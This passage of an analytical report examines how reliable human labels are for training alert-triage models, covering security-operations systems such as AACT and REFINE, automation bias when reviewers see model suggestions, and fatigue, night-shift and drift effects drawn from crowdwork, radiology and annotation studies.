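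Engineers can also wait for a later outcome, such as a confirmed theft or a patient's transfer to intensive care, before labelling an alert. The outcome can correct a hurried reviewer's mistake, for example when investigators trace a theft to a login she dismissed. But the response to an alert can change the outcome. Suppose a monitor correctly warns that a patient is deteriorating, and the rule counts a warning as true only if the patient enters intensive care within a day. If a careful nurse treats the patient and he recovers, the rule labels the warning false, whereas it labels the warning true if a hurried nurse ignores it and he gets worse and is transferred. Outcomes also arrive late, and an undiscovered intrusion never produces one.

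### Why wrong dismissals last longer

A senior colleague can correct a wrong escalation, but a wrongly dismissed alert usually leaves the queue for good. A missed attack and an unnecessary investigation also do unequal harm, which is why *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) treats triage as cost-sensitive.

This difference in checking changes which errors remain in the stored labels. In the earlier example, reviewers closed nine of the 99 true alerts and escalated 500 of the 9,999 false ones, a noise rate of 5%. Suppose senior analysts now check every escalation and judge each one correctly. They correct the 500 wrong escalations, but the nine wrong dismissals remain, so the noise rate falls to 0.09%. Despite this low rate, 9% of the attacks are still labelled "benign", and these errors train the model to ignore attacks.

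This correction works only if the database replaces the first label with the senior analyst's. If engineers train on the original decisions to escalate, the 500 wrong escalations stay in the data and train the model to raise more false alerts.

Checking only one kind of error could also change how reviewers label alerts. If senior analysts return an analyst's unnecessary escalations, but she never hears about the attacks she dismissed, she has a reason to escalate less. More of her label errors could then be wrongly dismissed attacks, even if she stays alert throughout her shift.

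### AACT

In *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025) describe a system that predicts what analysts will do with alerts and closes the ones they would probably dismiss. They built it at Sophos, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. When a Sophos analyst thinks an alert shows a real threat, she puts it into an investigation, which goes to the customer with suggested remedies. These alerts generally get their final label after the investigation has been reviewed. Any alert she leaves out gets the label "benign" immediately.

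That second rule resembles counting silence as "false", because the label depends on something the analyst did not do. But AACT distinguishes dismissed alerts from unresolved ones, which it leaves out when it calculates how often analysts investigate a type of alert.

The model predicts whether an alert will enter an investigation, not whether it is an attack. An unnecessary investigation therefore counts as a positive example even if the customer later confirms that the activity was harmless. The customer's verdict is a separate input to the model.

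Most of the other inputs also come from analysts' past behaviour. AACT calculates the share of alerts in the same category, or involving the same user or machine, that analysts investigated over the past day, week and month. Suppose analysts investigated three of the last ten alerts in a category, a rate of 30%. If a tired analyst then wrongly dismisses two more, the rate falls to 25%, and the next such alert will tend to get a lower score. The database updates these counts within five minutes, so a mistake can affect live decisions long before anyone retrains the model. Correcting the mistake later repairs the training data but can't recover an alert that AACT closed in the meantime.

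The six months of data contained 1,202,868 alerts. Turcotte and colleagues removed the 728,834 that an earlier version of the system had closed, so that the new model would not learn from that version's output. Analysts had investigated 161,886 of the remaining 474,034. In every test, the researchers trained the model on earlier alerts and used it to predict later ones. At a threshold that closed 34% of the alerts, the model missed 1.5% of those that analysts had investigated.

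In live use over another six-month period, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a reported false negative rate of 1.36%. To estimate that rate, the system sends analysts a sample, from every category, of the alerts it would otherwise close. These checks also provide human labels for alerts that would otherwise have none. But the estimate assumes the analysts are correct, so the 1.36% measures how well the system matches their judgments and could stay low even if both miss the same attacks.

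Nearly all of the events behind the missed alerts also triggered other alerts that AACT handled correctly. Turcotte and colleagues traced the two exceptions to alerts that analysts had mislabelled. This is direct evidence that a wrong human label can cause a deployed system to miss a security event. But two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and they include only events that someone later reported.

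According to the paper, which gives no count, customers report most mislabelled alerts in time for Sophos to correct them before training. Customers receive the investigations, so they are well placed to notice an unnecessary one, but they are less likely to learn of a threat that an analyst dismissed.

Turcotte and colleagues also tested AACT on a public data set of simulated attacks, where the labels don't come from analysts. It closed 95% of the alerts and missed 9% of the malicious ones. The researchers assumed that analysts had labelled every past alert correctly, so the test doesn't show how analysts' mistakes affect AACT.

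### REFINE and disagreement between analysts

REFINE, the agent that follows written triage rules, also learns from analysts' decisions. Chen and colleagues search for the rules that make the agent most accurate on 100 past alerts, provided that it escalates every alert the analysts escalated. If no set of rules meets this condition, people continue to handle all the alerts.

The team tested the rules on 150 later alerts in each of four categories. It averaged the figures over three runs and treated the analysts' decisions as correct when calculating accuracy and sensitivity.

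| Type of alert | Later alerts that analysts escalated | Accuracy, earlier alerts | Accuracy, later alerts | Sensitivity, later alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 78% | 63% | 100% |
| Suspicious program activity | 60 | 76% | 78% | 81% |
| Theft of login credentials | 19 | 91% | 54% | 100% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 99% | 98% | 100% |

For suspicious program activity, the agent missed about 12 of the 60 alerts that analysts had escalated, though it missed none in the earlier set. Its perfect score in the last row is based on only five alerts. High sensitivity also meant that the agent closed only about a third of the harmless phishing alerts, so people would still have had to read the rest.

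Accuracy fell most for credential theft, because 88% of the harmless later alerts came from programs that were absent from the earlier ones. The agent correctly dismissed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47% of those from unfamiliar ones. Escalating a harmless alert is a safer error than dismissing a real threat, because a person then reviews the alert.

The condition forces the rules to reproduce analysts' wrong escalations, while the agent gains accuracy by copying their wrong dismissals.

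Chen and colleagues argue that two analysts can legitimately give the same alert different labels because they work in different contexts or to different standards, so they don't regard inconsistent labels as noise. One company may tolerate a risk that another won't, and the right label can change over time. An address linked to an attacker may deserve escalation on Monday but not on Friday, if the company's firewall has blocked it in between. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) supports the general point. Its researchers did fieldwork as analysts in a SOC and found that local practice strongly shaped triage and that the final decision depended on knowledge of the organisation.

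That evidence makes local standards credible, but it doesn't show that any particular disagreement reflects one. REFINE's instructions tell the language model that similar alerts with different labels often differ in some other respect, and direct it to find that difference and add it to the rules. Suppose an analyst escalates a suspicious login at 9 a.m. and, tired, dismisses an almost identical one at 4:30 p.m. The model may find that the second login came from a newer laptop and write an exception for newer laptops, turning the analyst's lapse of attention into a rule.

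An experiment could test whether analysts respond differently to alerts because they have different standards or because they are tired. Researchers would give the same analysts the same 20 alerts twice, some weeks apart and in a new order, once early in a shift and once late. Half the analysts would do the late session first, so that practice didn't distort the comparison. If one analyst escalates 15 alerts both times and another escalates six both times, they probably have different standards. If the first analyst escalates 15 early in the shift and only eight late, her standard has changed, and fatigue is a likely explanation. Another group that saw few alerts before the late session would show whether the change came from handling alerts or from the hours awake.

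Ordinary records are weaker evidence because night staff may differ in experience and receive different alerts. Written reasons would help if someone could check them. For example, scheduled maintenance is a legitimate reason for dismissing an alert if the maintenance took place and the analyst knew about it. Confirmed attacks would also help, since a local standard that leads analysts to dismiss them repeatedly is hard to defend unless the organisation knowingly accepts the risk. Chen and colleagues report none of these comparisons, so their position is a reasonable assumption for some disagreements but remains untested for the rest.

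### When reviewers can see the model's answer

Sophos analysts see AACT's threat score, from 0 to 10, beside each alert, along with the main reasons for it. One reason might be that colleagues investigated most similar alerts. The score can help an analyst find serious threats sooner, but her label is then no longer independent of the model. If automation bias leads her to follow the score, engineers will train the next model partly on the current model's scores.

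A reviewer who sees the model's answer before labelling a case can make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model and a reviewer each answer 80% of yes-or-no cases correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of cases. If the reviewer sees the model's answer and copies it half the time, agreement rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68, or 84%. Her labels are still 80% accurate, but she now catches only 40% of the model's mistakes, down from 80%. Engineers who test the model against her labels will measure an accuracy of 84%, though its true accuracy is still 80%.

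*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this kind of inflation in a preregistered experiment with 410 paid annotators. In the main part, annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid-19 and vaccination in New York, and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided. Three others saw themes suggested by OpenAI's language model GPT-4, each in a different format: plain text, text identified as coming from AI, or highlighted answers on the form.

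The majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had proposed when they worked without its suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they saw them, depending on how the suggestions appeared. All five chose 8% of GPT-4's themes when unaided and 38% when the form highlighted them. Kappa would probably rise in such a case too, even though the annotators had become less independent.

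The researchers then tested the model against the majority labels by calculating an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The suggestions also changed the apparent findings about the speakers. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

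Annotators who saw suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for those who didn't, perhaps because they also had to rate the suggestions. About 12% of answers to basic comprehension questions were wrong, with no significant difference between groups. People can evidently follow a model's suggestions without rushing or losing track of the task, so a slow response doesn't guarantee an independent label.

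The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4's suggestions made the labels worse. The themes required interpretation, and the suggestions may have reminded annotators of themes they had overlooked. The annotators were also general online workers, and specialists who know the material might resist suggestions more.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure attributed to AI. Participants had to accept the figure or mark it wrong. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew the correct answers. They scored the last seven, of which four were wrong. Participants caught 82% of figures with altered digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the task's written definitions. Every participant saw suggestions,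 so the study can't show how many of these errors people would have made on their own. Still, the pattern suggests that reviewers are most likely to miss a model's mistakes when spotting them depends on knowing the rules.

Participants with favourable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptical ones did. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start didn't make people more careful than seeing three correct ones.

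Beck and colleagues also randomly assigned some participants to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one wrong. This group accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Its overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other participants, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. Overall accuracy alone would not have shown that the types of error had changed. If security analysts respond in the same way, a form that requires a written justification for escalating an alert, but not for closing it, will lead to more wrong dismissals, which are the errors that later review is least likely to catch.

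## How labelling reliability changes over sessions, shifts and long projects

If people label less accurately at certain times, engineers can use the time stored with each label to decide which labels to check. The evidence covers sessions of minutes or hours, working shifts, and projects lasting weeks or months. Practice can make people better at a task while tiredness makes them worse, and a chart of accuracy over time shows only the net result.

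If practice raises an annotator's accuracy by four percentage points over three hours while fatigue lowers it by four, her measured accuracy stays flat. A break can help to separate the two effects, because people keep most of what they have learnt but recover from some of their tiredness. If her accuracy is higher just after lunch than just before it, fatigue was probably lowering it before the break.

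### Practice and fatigue within a session

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) looked for signs of fatigue in three jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other workers' questions and answers. Each task contained several items and took three or four minutes. The analysis covered people who completed at least 100 tasks in one job.

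| Job | Workers analysed | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 of 2,674 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 of 2,179 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 of 3,913 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

In the two writing jobs, an item counted as correct if most workers who checked it accepted it. In the checking job, accuracy meant agreement with the majority. The majority was a reasonable standard, since the researchers judged 1,000 items themselves and agreed with it on 98.2% of them.

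Workers also got faster, taking 4.5 seconds to check an item at first and under 3.4 seconds later. Their writing became a little more repetitive, and about 7% of those describing images used stock phrases that would fit almost any picture. Those phrases could still be correct, so the accuracy figures did not reflect this loss of effort. A security analyst who closes alerts with the same code out of habit could go unnoticed for the same reason.

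Because people changed so little, their early work predicted their later work. Among those who had done at least 200 question-writing tasks, average accuracy on the first five predicted accuracy on the final tenth with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when guessing the group average for everyone. Five tasks take about 20 minutes, so an employer could identify weak annotators on their first day. But the prediction mostly reflects differences between people, so it would work almost as well if everyone's accuracy fell by a point or two.

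These results are weaker evidence about single sessions than they seem, because Hata and colleagues measured time as the share of a person's total tasks completed, and people returned to the job over several weeks. The halfway point might fall at the start of one worker's session and at the end of another's. A decline within each session, followed by recovery overnight, would therefore largely disappear from the average.

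Accuracy could also be stable because workers chose their own hours. They had up to two and a half hours to finish a four-minute task, so they could take a break whenever they felt tired, and they could leave the job altogether. Most left before reaching 100 tasks, which removed them from the analysis. Suppose 100 people start at 90% accuracy, and after a few hours 40 of them fall to 80% and quit. The 60 who stay still score 90%, so measured accuracy doesn't change. An employer who kept all 100 working would see accuracy fall to 86%.

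An experiment by the same team shows strong self-selection in who keeps working. The researchers gave 1,134 workers sets of 58 image descriptions to check, three of which had known answers. They rejected work from people whose accuracy on their last 30 known-answer items fell below a threshold, set at 96% for some workers and 70% for others. Some workers could see their score and threshold. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, and neither the threshold nor its visibility had a significant effect on it. But of the 267 people who could see a 96% threshold, 200 stopped working once their score fell below it.

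The workers who quit had not necessarily become less accurate. Two mistakes in 30 items were enough to put a worker below 96%, and someone with a constant accuracy of 94% has about a 54% chance of making at least two, so many of those who quit may have been ordinary workers who were unlucky. The experiment shows that people leave when continuing looks risky, but not that tired people leave first. It is also weak evidence about long sessions, because the average participant did about ten tasks, or 40 minutes of work, and the known-answer items were deliberately easy.

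Unlike nurses or security analysts, these volunteers could log off when their concentration faded. Their stable performance therefore doesn't contradict the lower catch rate that Anthropic found among testers who had already answered 50 or more permission prompts.

Chung, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity*, studied ten analysts at a financial services company who labelled emails as part of their jobs. Each judged 20 outgoing emails a day for eight working days, looking for employees who might be sending confidential files to their own addresses. The analysts could see subject lines and attachment names, but not the contents. A machine learning model selected most of the emails as suspicious and learnt from the analysts' answers.

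Afterwards, eight of the ten said they had become better at the task, but they rated this improvement at only 5.6 out of 10 on average. Their confidence in their labels had barely changed, from 5.7 before the study to 5.9 after it. Nobody told them which of their answers were right, so they had little basis for judging their progress.

Five of the analysts labelled the same emails every day, and their agreement tended to fall. Chung and colleagues suggest that the lack of feedback and discussion, or uneven motivation, might explain this. Four of the ten analysts reported some trouble staying motivated. The sessions lasted about ten minutes, too short for much fatigue. Each analyst could have become more practised at applying a personal rule while the rules grew further apart. In that case, all five could truthfully report that the task felt easier even as their agreement fell.

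The share of the model's 14 main suspects that the analysts marked as anomalous also rose, from 16% on the first day to 31% on the last. Chung and colleagues interpret this as the model getting better at finding anomalies. The analysts may also have become more willing to call an email anomalous, and the study did not measure their accuracy directly.

Before the study, one analyst spent about two working days a week reviewing more than 1,000 emails. An outside vendor trained an earlier model on the company's manual labels, but only 4% of the emails that model flagged were true anomalies. Chung and colleagues suspected that poor labels were partly responsible, though a low base rate of anomalies could also explain the result.

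### Hours worked, time of day and lost sleep

An analyst ten hours into a night shift has been working longer than a colleague who has just started in the morning. She is also working when she would normally be asleep, may have slept badly the day before, and may have a longer or shorter queue. Some of the best evidence on these differences comes from radiology. Radiologists write a report on each scan, and in many hospitals a more senior radiologist then rereads the scan, so researchers can count the disagreements.

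In their review *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, Aquino, Shah and Kaplan (2025) report that radiologists' errors occur on average 8.97 hours into a shift and peak between hours 10 and 12. They credit these figures to Hanna and colleagues' 2018 analysis of 2.9 million examinations. Errors spread evenly over a ten-hour shift would occur five hours in on average, so unless the shifts were much longer than ten hours, the errors must have been concentrated towards the end. But Aquino, Shah and Kaplan don't report how many scans radiologists read in each hour. A radiologist who reads twice as many scans late in a shift will make twice as many errors then, even if her accuracy stays the same.

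The review cites a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues for its comparison of day and night. In MRI and CT angiography, which produces images of blood vessels, the rate of major discrepancies was 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. Overnight scans had eight more major discrepancies per 10,000 than daytime scans, an increase of about half. For ordinary X-rays, ultrasound and other CT scans, the rates were 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight, a difference of one scan in 10,000, which only a very large data set could distinguish from chance.

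These percentages don't separate the effect of lost sleep from the effects of workload or the kind of patient who needs a scan overnight. Another experiment by Hanna and colleagues, which Aquino and colleagues describe, comes closer to isolating it. Radiologists examined 20 bone X-rays, 15 of them with fractures, once after a nine-hour day shift and once after a nine-hour overnight shift. They performed worse after the night shift, although they spent longer on each case, 36 seconds on average compared with 25. Shift length and the number of test cases can't explain the difference, since both were the same. But the experiment can't separate lost sleep from time of day, and the workload before the test might have differed between the shifts.

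The causes may also reinforce one another. According to Aquino and colleagues, lack of sleep impairs performance more the longer someone stays on a task. If so, adding the average effect of a night shift to the average effect of a long shift would underestimate the decline at the end of a long night shift.

### Why some hospitals find no night effect

Several hospital studies have found no significant decline in reliability at night, or even fewer corrections. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* (Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues, 2023) rechecked 1,006 X-rays of injured limbs and pelvises in Finland. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted corrections to 8,338 emergency reports at a Shanghai hospital. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents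 on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) examined 993 overnight scans in Nottingham. *Reporting Discrepancy Resolved by Findings and Time* (York, Jenkins and Ireland, 2019) found a more mixed result in 2,947 ankle X-rays from Glasgow.

| Study | First readers | Second reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huhtanen and colleagues | Specialists and residents, with more residents at night | Two specialists who had not seen the first report | No significant difference in errors between shifts |
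| Wu and colleagues | The same 14 junior radiologists by day and night | Senior radiologists revising the report during their own shifts | Corrections to 25.1% of reports by day and 21.9% at night, not a significant difference |
| Dean and colleagues | 11 residents, overnight only | Consultants the next morning | Discrepancies in 14.5% of reports, with no significant difference by hour |
| York and colleagues | Emergency doctors | Two consultants who could see the first report | Significantly more minor discrepancies from 8 p.m. to midnight |

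A lighter caseload could explain part of the fall in correction rates during a shift, but not all of it. Radiologists in Shanghai handled about 26 reports an hour by day and 20 at night. On night shifts, they handled 30 an hour until 2 a.m. and about ten afterwards, and the correction rate fell from 22.9% to 19.0%. On day shifts, the caseload fell much less, from 30 an hour before 11 a.m. to 24 afterwards, yet the correction rate fell more, from 28.9% to 22.2%.

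Researchers have also used a light caseload to explain opposite results. Wu and colleagues suggest that it gave radiologists more time to think at night, while York and colleagues suggest it might have led to more discrepancies. Either could be true in a particular hospital, since too much work causes overload and too little can cause boredom. A study by Sammer and colleagues, cited by Aquino's team, fits neither explanation well. Its paediatric radiologists had their lowest rate of reports flagged as learning opportunities between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., when they handled the most scans per hour.

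Rest rules might have protected the Shanghai staff. Nobody worked more than 12 hours in a row, and everyone had at least 24 hours off before a night shift and 48 hours after it. The study therefore compared rested people working at night with people on an ordinary daytime schedule. It provides little evidence about an analyst who works a day shift and then covers for a sick colleague overnight. York and colleagues did not know how long each doctor had been working, so they couldn't distinguish someone starting at 8 p.m. from someone who had been there since morning.

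The people who work nights may also differ from those who work days. In the Finnish sample, residents read 35% of the daytime X-rays but 61% of those from the evening and night. Staffing alone doesn't explain the results, because the share of injuries correctly identified fell in both groups, from 91% to 83% for residents and from 89% to 85% for specialists. The Shanghai study avoided this problem by comparing the same 14 people across shifts. Ten of them had lower correction rates at night, but one person's rate rose from 20% to 34%, so an average can hide a few people whose night labels need much closer checking.

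Like the crowd workers, radiologists who specialise in nights are partly self-selected. Aquino and colleagues report that two thirds of those who gave up after-hours posts did so within three years. Those who remain may tolerate the hours unusually well, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate a colleague who works one night a month would be.

The person who does the second reading can change the result too. A correction requires the junior radiologist to make a mistake and the senior one to notice it:

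correction rate = share of reports with a mistake × share of mistakes noticed

The correction rate can fall even as juniors make more mistakes, if seniors miss more of them. Suppose juniors make mistakes in 30% of reports by day and seniors notice five sixths of them, giving a correction rate of 25%. If juniors make mistakes in 33% of reports at night and tired seniors notice only two thirds, the rate falls to 22%. The inputs are invented, but the resulting correction rates closely match the observed ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the seniors may have reviewed less rigorously as their shifts went on. They also suggest that feedback from the seniors helped juniors improve during a shift, which would be a real gain from practice. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. In their closing summary, they call the night rate significantly lower, but their own test gave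 a p-value of 0.24, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The check in Nottingham was more consistent because consultants reviewed the whole night's work the following morning. Discrepancies did not rise steadily towards the end of the shift. When the hourly counts are added up, 6.1% of scans reported before 3 a.m. had a discrepancy that could have changed treatment, compared with 4.7% of those reported later. The study had no daytime group, so it can't show whether the residents were worse throughout the night than they would have been by day. It also covered only three weeks, and Dean and colleagues split the scans into 13 one-hour groups, some with only about 20 scans, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change from hour to hour.

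In Glasgow, X-rays first read between 8 p.m. and midnight had 29 minor discrepancies, compared with about 15 expected if the time of day made no difference. Major discrepancies were more common after midnight, with 18 compared with an expected 12, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. The consultants could see the first report, which might have made them more likely to accept it. The analysis also left out more than half of the original 6,886 X-rays, mostly because nobody had properly recorded whether the two readings agreed.

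The Finnish study had the strongest second reading, because its two specialists judged every X-ray without seeing the original report. Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Correction* that their software had swapped sensitivity and specificity in the published results. They had coded a normal X-ray as zero, and the software treated the lower number as the disease. The original tables suggested that readers raised more false alarms in the evening and at night but missed hardly any more injuries. The corrected figures show that they missed more injuries but raised hardly any more false alarms. Sensitivity was 89% by day and 84% in the evening and at night, while specificity was 92% and 91%.

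The team says the correction doesn't affect its conclusions, and the main comparison of errors between shifts is still not significant (p = 0.57). But that test combines missed injuries with false alarms. The five-point drop in sensitivity may be due to chance, because the margins of error for the two figures overlap. If it is real, it would add missed injuries, the errors an alert queue is least likely to correct. In a study of this size, a non-significant result is weak evidence that night work doesn't make labels less reliable.

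The strongest evidence for a night effect comes from the large comparison of difficult scans and the small fracture experiment. They make some decline at night likely, at least for hard cases. The hospital studies suggest that the decline can be small enough for rest, caseload and staffing to hide.

### When a radiology report becomes a label

None of these radiology studies trained a model, and the radiologists were reading scans, not responding to alerts. A radiology report enters a retraining loop only when someone extracts an answer from it, such as "fracture" or "no fracture", and attaches that answer to the scan as a label. If researchers ask a separate panel to reread the scans and train a model on the panel's answers, the original reports aren't the labels.

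If a hospital does train on its reports, it matters whether it uses the provisional or final versions. In Nottingham, 56 of the 993 provisional reports (5.6%) contained a discrepancy that could have altered treatment, and engineers who used those reports would copy the errors. The final reports would pass on only the mistakes that consultants missed or introduced, and the relevant time would be that of the consultant's morning reading rather than the resident's reading at 4 a.m. Another 21 scans had only a senior resident's report, so the night reading was final. An archive can therefore contain both kinds of label with no obvious way to tell them apart.

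In Shanghai, the seniors finalised reports during their own shifts, so their tiredness could also affect the final label. In the Finnish sample, the original reports missed 67 findings, and any model trained directly on those reports would have learnt from the misses.

Radiology also has a safeguard that many alert queues lack. Consultants in Nottingham reread scans that residents had called normal, and 45 of the 56 serious discrepancies were findings the resident had not mentioned. In a security queue where senior analysts see only escalated alerts, nobody would recheck the equivalent cases. Radiology's error rates after review could therefore make night-time security labels look safer than they are.

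### Breaks and rotating shifts

Improvement after breaks is more direct evidence of fatigue than a decline over a shift. Aquino and colleagues cite a randomized study in which radiologists became less accurate during long reading sessions, and other research in which residents' reports got worse with more hours of work but improved after breaks. That improvement is hard to explain by lack of skill, although a break might coincide with a quieter period. The review recommends overlapping shifts so that people can take breaks, which requires enough staff.

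Some of the evidence on shifts comes from accident rates. Aquino and colleagues cite an analysis across several industries in which the risk of injuries and accidents was 30% higher on night shifts, and 81% higher on those in hospitals. The risk also rose with the length of the shift. Injuries are a poor substitute for labelling errors, because a person can be alert enough to avoid injury and still miss a faint fracture.

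Guidance from other fields recommends no more than three night shifts in a row, at least 11 hours between shifts, and shifts of nine hours or less. Dedicated paediatric emergency radiologists, however, most commonly work seven nights in a row and then have 14 days off. Studies of rotating schedules suggest that moving from day to evening to night, with only three or four nights at a time, may be better for workers' health and home life. These benefits are good reasons to prefer such a schedule, but they don't show that it makes workers more accurate.

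Hata's team, Chung's team and the Setswana study described below did not assign breaks or compare rotating shifts, though other researchers may have done so with annotators or security analysts. Radiology is therefore an indirect guide to how breaks and shifts affect these workers. Its cases are also much more balanced than many alert queues, since 41% of the Finnish X-rays were abnormal. A security analyst who sees one true alert in 100 might lose concentration sooner, and the radiology results would not show it.

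A randomized trial of breaks, scored on alerts with known answers, would be more informative if researchers ran it on both day and night shifts with the same caseload. If breaks helped equally on both shifts, time on task would be the more likely cause of the decline in accuracy. If they helped mainly at night, lack of sleep probably made the decline worse.

### Agreement over a ten-week project

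A long project can produce inconsistent labels even when no single session is tiring. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students as they labelled tweets in Setswana, their native language, which is spoken mainly in South Africa and Botswana. The students practised on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then each labelled the same seven batches of 500. They marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify.

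The study uses a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of possible labels, or 0.2 for five labels. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, which means two annotators gave the same answer about 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end. The largest drop was from 0.82 in the fourth batch to 0.64 in the fifth. Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" by a common convention and doesn't show the decline. Researchers on an earlier project in three Nigerian languages also reported falling agreement but did not investigate why.

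Fatigue is an obvious suspect. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that annotators increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which they interpret as a sign of working on autopilot. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the last two batches, with the clearest increase for two of the three people. But careful annotators produce runs as well. If tweets arrive in random order, the expected length is

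average run = 1 / (1 − sum of the squared share of each label)

About 15% of the final labels were positive, 41% negative and 42% neutral. With those shares, the average run of identical labels would be nearly 1.6 tweets long even if everyone considered each tweet carefully. If the shares shifted to 10%, 35% and 55%, the average would rise to almost 1.8. Longer runs could therefore come from inattention, but they could also mean that annotators had come to favour one label or that later batches contained more tweets of one kind.

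Agreement dropped sharply only after labelling speed had levelled off, so the timings don't support rushing as a simple explanation. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but most of that change came early, while agreement was still high. Tweets on which all three students agreed had also taken about as long to label as those on which they differed. At these speeds, 3,500 tweets would take each person roughly ten to 20 hours, spread over ten weeks, which is very little labelling to cause lasting exhaustion. University deadlines also fell during the fifth batch, so the students could have been tired or distracted for reasons unrelated to the tweets.

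The time that passed between the three people's labels had a much stronger relationship with agreement.

| Time between the first and last label for a tweet | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time have similar energy levels and see borderline cases similarly. That doesn't easily explain the sudden drop in the table. Labellers' standards are unlikely to change much in half an hour, yet kappa was already down to 0.80 for tweets labelled between one and 60 minutes apart, and it was no lower for gaps of up to a day.

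The 901 tweets in the top row suggest another explanation. According to the paper, the annotators worked independently and could not see one another's labels. But if the time each person takes varies by about ten seconds per tweet, two annotators who start together will typically be a minute apart after only 20 tweets. All three annotators stayed within a minute of one another on these 901 tweets, so they probably coordinated in some way, perhaps by sitting together and moving on at the same time. They may also have discussed the answers. The timestamps can't prove that they did, but discussion would explain near-perfect agreement on a task with many borderline cases.

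The gaps grew over the project, from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last. Kappa would be about 0.98 for a batch in which every gap was under a minute, and about 0.65 for one in which every gap was over a day. The shift towards longer gaps could therefore explain most of the fall in kappa from 0.92 to 0.60, without anyone becoming less careful. In that case, the early labels would have been less independent than the later ones, but not necessarily more accurate.

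Drifting standards, unlike working together, might explain why agreement was lower after more than a day than after an hour. Most disagreements were between negative and neutral, with 1,448 cases compared with 420 between positive and neutral. Under the written instructions, a factual statement about a bad event was neutral and an explicit judgement was negative. An annotator might read "the clinic was closed again" as a plain fact in March and as a complaint in May. If her colleagues don't change in the same way, agreement falls even when everyone is concentrating.

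The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether this happened. It says in one place that confusion between negative and neutral intensified in later batches, and in another that it stayed stable while disagreement increased across all pairs of labels. The first pattern would suggest that the annotators' boundary between the two labels drifted, and the second that they became less attentive overall. The later tweets may also have been harder to label. Agreement hardly varied with a tweet's length or with the language-detection software's confidence score for Setswana, but neither measure captures irony or indirect criticism.

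Abdulmumin and colleagues published the timestamps, so other researchers can compare early and late batches using only tweets with similar gaps between labels. If agreement still falls, the end of coordinated work can't fully explain the drop. Separating drift from fatigue would require each annotator to relabel some of her early tweets without seeing her previous answers. Her changes would tend to go in both directions if she had become careless, but mostly one way, such as from neutral to negative, if her standard had drifted.

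## How labelling reliability differs between work settings

An annotator who is unsure about a tweet can read it again. A nurse with several patients and an alarm sounding often has no time to take a second look, and she may not know that anyone will use her response as a label. These questions help to compare workplaces: how often are alerts true, how soon does anyone learn the truth, how much time and effort does a careful answer take, who checks it, and is labelling the job or a by-product of other work? The answers affect how many mistakes people make and which ones stay in the training data.

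### Hospital wards

Papers on hospital alarms often state that 80% to 99% of alarms are false or clinically unimportant. Fernandes, Miles and Lucena (2020), in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, attribute this range to "studies" but cite only one publication. They also describe a count by Lawless, which shows how much the figure depends on definitions. Staff in a children's intensive care unit recorded 2,176 alarms over seven days and judged 1,481 (68%) to be false. Staff actions set off another 576 (26%), and 119 (5%) led to a change in treatment.

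Strictly false alarms made up 68% of alarms, which is below the usual range. Adding the alarms that staff set off brings the total to about 94%, which is within that range. But an alarm that sounds while a nurse repositions a patient may reflect a real change in the signal. "Unimportant" is also a broad category here, because it includes any alarm that led a nurse to examine a patient and correctly leave the treatment unchanged.

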